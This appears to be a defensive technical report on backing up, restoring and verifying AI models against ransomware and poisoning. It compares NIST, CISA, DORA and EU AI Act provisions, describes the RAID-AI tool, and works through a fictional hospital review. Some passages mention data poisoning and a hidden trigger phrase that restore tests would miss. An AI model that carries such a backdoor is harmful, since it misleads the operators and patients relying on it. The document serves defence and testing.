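NIST is adapting the framework to AI in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). Under the preliminary draft of December 2025, PR.DS-11 means that organisations should keep protected, regularly tested backups of validated model versions, clean training datasets and configuration files, so that they can recover quickly from poisoning or a compromised model. This is the closest any of the main texts comes to listing model artifacts. The words "validated" and "clean" require somebody to have tested the model and data before the backup ran.

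The draft's entry on backups doesn't mention immutability, so a company that followed only the draft could have a tested backup that an intruder can delete. The 2024 guide by the NSA and its partners recommends immutable backups for AI systems but doesn't recommend practising restores, so a company that followed only the guide could have a backup it has never tried to restore.

Megas and colleagues also recommend that incident response plans cover restoring earlier versions of models and possibly of datasets, since version control for code is not enough. They warn that recovery can be as simple as restoring data or as hard as retraining the whole model.

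The draft is weaker on checking a restored model. It gives separate advice for securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attacks by people who use AI. For AI used in cyber defence, Megas and colleagues want the organisation to check restored models and data for leftover poisoning, and to confirm that the system performs as expected before it goes back into service. For securing AI systems in general, the same item says only that "standard cybersecurity practices apply". A hospital restoring a diagnostic model would find no advice there to test the model's behaviour, although a poisoned diagnostic model could do at least as much harm as a poisoned spam filter, which the cyber defence advice covers.

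Megas and colleagues advise all organisations to test backups and earlier models regularly for "concept drift". This happens when the world changes and a model's training data no longer resembles what it has to deal with, even though the stored model is unchanged. An insurer that restores a two-year-old claims model may have an exact, untampered copy that handles new kinds of claim badly, and an integrity check would not show this.

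#### Progress since the draft

NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a working session in April, proposes dropping the draft's priority levels, which had rated AI backups as "moderate" for securing AI systems. Its reasons include that priorities differ between industries and that AI changes too fast for a fixed ranking. Some commenters wanted minimum standards for several practices, including "recovery acceptance tests", which a restored system would have to pass before going back into use. A minimum standard for these tests would be the most useful addition for model backups, because the draft leaves each organisation to decide what a restored model must do to pass.

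NIST also prefers to replace "standard cybersecurity practices apply" with "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified". If it made that substitution everywhere, the entry on verifying restored assets would be clearly wrong, because the neighbouring column lists two AI-specific considerations.

NIST had planned to publish a fuller draft during 2026. In mid-November, the project's page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, still showed the status "Reviewing Comments" and listed no draft after the December 2025 one.

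#### CISA's goals and EU law

CISA's Cybersecurity Performance Goals are a voluntary list for operators of critical infrastructure. The 2023 edition recommends backing up the systems needed for operations at least once a year, storing the backups separately from the originals, and testing them at least once a year. A yearly backup would be of little use for a model in training. A released model that never changes needs only one good copy, so the yearly test matters more than the yearly backup.

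The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is stricter, because it binds banks, insurers and most other financial firms. Article 12 requires them to decide which data to back up and how often, and to test their backup and restoration procedures periodically. A firm that restores data using its own systems must use ones that are physically and logically separate from the source system. It must also check recovered data to keep its integrity as high as possible. The article doesn't mention AI models or immutable storage, but it covers data in general, so a supervisor could reasonably ask an insurer to show that it has restored its claims model.

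The EU AI Act covers backups in much less detail. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that set prices for life or health insurance, to be resilient to errors and faults. Developers may achieve this through technical redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans". Here a backup plan probably means a fallback that keeps the service running, such as handing decisions to staff, rather than a stored copy of the model. Either would be optional. The article also requires, where appropriate, measures against the poisoning of training data and pre-trained components, but doesn't list backups among them.

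| Text | Model artifacts | Immutability | Restore tests | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSF 2.0, PR.DS-11 | Not named | Not named | Yes | No |
| Cyber AI Profile draft, PR.DS-11 | Models, training data, configuration | Not named | Yes, regularly | No |
| CISA's goals, 2023 edition | Not named | Not named | Yes, at least yearly | No |
| DORA, Article 12 | Not named | Not named | Yes, periodically | Yes, for EU financial firms |
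| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Named for poisoning, not for backups | Not named | Not named | Yes, for high-risk systems, but backup plans are optional |

Companies that sell immutable storage recommend it more often than other organisations do. Microsoft's *RaMP checklist* tells organisations to make backups of critical systems immutable. It also says the backups must not already be infected, which immutability can't ensure. The non-profit Center for Internet Security (CIS) asks for a documented recovery process that covers what to restore, in what order, and how to secure the backups. Specifying the order is useful for AI systems because a language model can't run without its tokenizer, and a chatbot may also need its vector index.

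A company can therefore comply with most of these texts without locking any files, so a reviewer who wants to know whether backups would survive an intruder has to ask further questions.

### RAID-AI, a self-assessment for AI systems

RAID-AI (Ransomware Assessment and Incident Defense Framework for AI Systems) is a free web tool, released in October 2026, intended to supply such questions. According to *New Framework Puts Ransomware Resilience for AI Systems in Focus* (Poireault, 2026), Behnaz Karimi developed it over two years with help from Yuvaraj Govindarajulu. Both volunteer at OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, where they co-lead a project on listing the components of AI systems. Karimi and Govindarajulu (2025) had earlier discussed how to adapt ordinary ransomware defences to AI in a conference talk.

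A security team rates its maturity from 0 to 5 on each control in a list. General controls include recovery, staff training and protecting sensitive data, while the AI-specific ones cover areas such as data, tools and the environment a model runs in. The console shows the results in dashboards, produces a report highlighting weaknesses, and links the controls to the CSF and to version 2.0 of CISA's goals.

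RAID-AI doesn't connect to a company's systems, ask for documents or verify anything itself. This makes it safe to use, because the company doesn't have to give an outside service access to its models. But if a team wrongly believes its backups are locked, the report will contain the same mistake.

Because recovery is one of the general controls, a team could score it based on its office files and never consider whether it can restore its model registry. It would be better to score recovery twice, once for ordinary systems and once for models.

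Average scores can also mislead. A company that gives itself 4 for each of five backup controls and 0 for restore tests averages 3.3, which looks respectable. But a restore works only if every step works, so the lowest score is a better guide to recovery than the average. If a restore depends on five independent steps that each succeed 90% of the time, it succeeds 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time.

Low scores are more believable than high ones, since staff have little reason to invent a weakness. Karimi recommends that security managers, engineers and AI specialists fill in the assessment together. If the manager would give restore tests a 4 and the engineer would give them a 1, the team learns that they disagree, which neither score would show alone.

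SANS Institute's *Self-Assessment Tool* (2026) addresses optimistic self-ratings more directly. It uses 15 questions about AI security to place an organisation in one of five stages. Under its rules, an organisation should rate a capability no higher than stage 2 if it has no documented evidence to support the claim. This rule would improve any self-assessment, although the documents may also be wrong.

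Karimi told Poireault that ransomware attacks on AI systems are slowly starting to happen, and pointed to an April 2025 report on data poisoning by ransomware groups and to the alleged theft of models from Novo Nordisk. Neither is a confirmed case of an attacker encrypting a model. The ENCFORGE program is better evidence that someone wants to encrypt models.

### Ranking the evidence

A reviewer can gather five main kinds of evidence about a model backup. They are ranked here from weakest to strongest, by how much of the recovery they put to the test:

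| Evidence | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| A statement or policy | What the company intends or believes | That anyone has done it |
| A settings check | Which locks, keys and permissions exist that day | That the copies are complete or usable |
| An attempted deletion on a test copy | That the storage service refuses the requests tried | That other attacks would fail, or that the files would restore |
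| A timed restore | That staff can get the files back, and how quickly | That the model was sound when the backup ran |
| A behavioural test of the restored model | That the model behaves as recorded on the test inputs | That it has no hidden trigger |

Reviewers still need the weaker kinds of evidence when they have stronger evidence, because each kind shows something different. For example, a model restored from an unlocked copy can pass every behavioural test even though an intruder could delete that copy the next day.

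#### Checking the settings

"Our backups are immutable" might refer to a governance lock, a compliance lock, an unlocked Azure policy or a snapshot on the same machine as the original data. The reviewer should ask which one is meant and then check the configuration, preferably through a read-only login or by watching an engineer query it, because a screenshot may be out of date or show a different bucket.

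In S3, the reviewer needs a list of every stored version with its lock mode and retain-until date, because the bucket's default lock may not cover some files. The reviewer also needs to record who can bypass a governance lock, who controls the encryption keys and who can close the account.

Auditors often check a sample of files, which works well for common faults but can miss rare ones. If 5% of files have no lock, a random sample of 59 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If a model consists of 200 files and only the tokenizer is unlocked, the same size sample misses it about 70% of the time, and a single missing lock can matter. A program can check all 200 files in seconds, so there is little reason to sample.

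#### Trying to delete a test copy

To test whether the settings work as the company thinks, the reviewer asks an engineer to try deleting a file. The engineer uses a dummy file because the attempt may succeed, and uploads it to a test bucket with the same settings as the real backups but a one-day lock. The engineer then logs in with the most powerful account an intruder could plausibly steal and tries to delete the file, shorten its lock and delete its encryption key. Afterwards they check that the file still opens.

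To test the lock, the engineer has to include the version ID in the delete request, because S3 appears to delete a locked file when the request gives only its name, even though the locked version remains. If S3 refuses the request, the login may have lacked permission, which doesn't show that the lock held. An administrator who can change permissions could grant the missing one and try again. The engineer should therefore use a login that already has every permission, including the one that bypasses governance mode.

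Some attacks are too dangerous to try on the real backups, such as closing the account that holds them. To learn what closing it would do, the reviewer has to rely on the provider's documentation or test with a spare account.

#### Timing a restore

A restore test should simulate conditions after an attack. Someone other than the usual engineer restores the model in a clean account, without the production logins. The team measures the time from the decision to restore until the model serves its first request, then compares the files' hashes with a manifest stored elsewhere.

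A restore needs more than the backup copies. MITRE (2023), a non-profit research organisation, publishes criteria for recovering from scratch after an attack. They cover system architecture, dependencies, staff procedures and documentation as well as backup technology. The attack may also have destroyed something a model server depends on, such as a login service, a driver for its graphics processors or a password in a vault. TrustedSec also looks for instructions on emergency access to backups and for offline copies of important configuration files.

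A small test can also mislead reviewers about how long a large recovery would take. Suppose restoring one 140-gigabyte model takes 40 minutes, with two minutes for the transfer and 38 for manual work. For 50 models, the transfers take about an hour and a half over the same link, but the manual work takes one engineer almost 32 hours. A reviewer who looked only at network speed would miss those 32 hours. Reviewers therefore have good reason to ask about recovery at full scale, as TrustedSec does, or at least to have several models restored at once.

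#### Testing the restored model

The last step is to compare the restored model's answers with the locked record of what the approved model answered.

Suppose the insurer from the earlier examples restores its claims model and runs 300 old claims through it, and all 300 answers match the record. If the model gave different answers on 1% of such claims, it would have about a 5% chance of matching all 300. So the insurer can be fairly confident that the rate of different answers is below 1%.

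The calculation holds only for claims like those in the test. If none of the 300 contains the phrase "storm ledger reference", the test provides no information about how the model treats claims that do. Testing 30,000 ordinary claims would reduce the 1% to about 0.01%, but it would still not cover claims containing the phrase.

All five kinds of evidence go out of date. A restore test in March does not cover a backup program that engineers replaced in April. CIS asks organisations to review their recovery documentation every year and after significant changes, and the same schedule suits tests. For models, a new file format or a new training system should count as a significant change.

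### A worked review

A fictional company sells speech-recognition software to hospitals. Every week a program copies its 140-gigabyte model to a separate AWS backup account, where S3 locks each copy for 30 days in governance mode. The encryption key for the copies is in the main production account. Nobody has ever restored the model from a copy.

In a self-assessment, the company's security manager might rate its backups 4 out of 5 because the company has regular copies, a separate account, encryption and a lock, which is more than many companies have. A reviewer who checks the settings and interviews two engineers reports four findings, in order of importance.

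**Nobody has tested a restore.** This problem comes first because it affects every kind of loss, including accidents, and may mean that the company has no usable backup, as some of the Dutch ransomware victims discovered.

**An intruder in the production account can make every copy unreadable.** Most employees and programs use the production account, so it is probably the easiest to break into. An intruder with an administrator's login there could schedule the encryption key for deletion without touching the backup account. The copies would become unreadable at once and unrecoverable after as little as seven days. The next weekly backup would fail because the key no longer works, but possibly only hours before AWS deletes the key. A reviewer could reasonably put this finding first, especially if many people have administrator rights in production.

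**Two administrators can delete locked copies** because they have permission to bypass governance mode in the backup account. In the test, one of them deletes a dummy file within seconds. This finding ranks below the key because an intruder would also have to break into the backup account. An intruder who did could delete the copies immediately, with no waiting period in which to cancel the deletion.

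**The lock is too short for slow tampering.** If the company takes 60 days to notice tampering and ten to restore, it needs a lock of at least 77 days. Its 30-day lock is long enough only if it notices within 13 days. This finding comes last because it matters only for tampering, which hardly appears in the public record of attacks, whereas the other three also matter for ransomware. However, undetected tampering with a model used in hospitals could harm patients, so the company should still fix this soon.

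| Finding | Evidence that would close it | Evidence that would not |
|---|---|---|
| No restore test | A second engineer restores the model in a clean account within the target time; hashes match and the model passes its recorded tests | A log showing that every backup job succeeded |
| Key in the main account | New copies use a key in a separate account; a production administrator tries to delete a test key there and fails | A policy that forbids deleting keys |
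| Governance mode | A list shows compliance mode on every new copy; the strongest login fails to delete a test version | A promise to remove the two administrators' bypass permission |
| 30-day lock | Every file in each new set has a date at least 77 days away; S3 rejects a test upload with a one-day lock | A screenshot of a 77-day default |

The company should make the fixes in a different order from the findings. Lengthening the governance lock takes minutes and is easy to reverse, so it can happen on the first day. At S3 Standard prices, the longer lock raises the monthly storage bill from about $14 to $35. The switch to compliance mode should wait until a restore has succeeded, because otherwise the company might lock incomplete copies for 77 days and pay for files it cannot use or delete.

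In the restore test, the second engineer needs nine hours, although the company had told its hospital customers to expect four. The engineer spends six of the nine hours finding someone who can grant access to the encryption key. The model then produces gibberish, because the backup program copies the weights and configuration but not the tokenizer, which a developer had stored with the application's code. The engineer finds a copy on a colleague's laptop, which an attack on the whole company might also have encrypted.

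The company adds the tokenizer to the backup and creates a new key in a separate account, with written instructions for emergency access. It makes a fresh copy of the model under the new key. The older copies still depend on the old key, so the company has to keep that key and restrict who can delete it until those copies are no longer needed. A second restore takes three hours, the hashes match, and the model transcribes 200 recorded test sentences exactly as it did at release.

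Before the company locks anything in compliance mode, the reviewer asks what else is in the backup. The program also copies the training data, which includes recordings of patients. A patient may ask the company to erase a recording, and a 77-day compliance lock would prevent that. The company therefore puts the recordings in a separate bucket with a 30-day lock, and uses the 77-day lock for the model, its tokenizer and its test sentences, which actors recorded.
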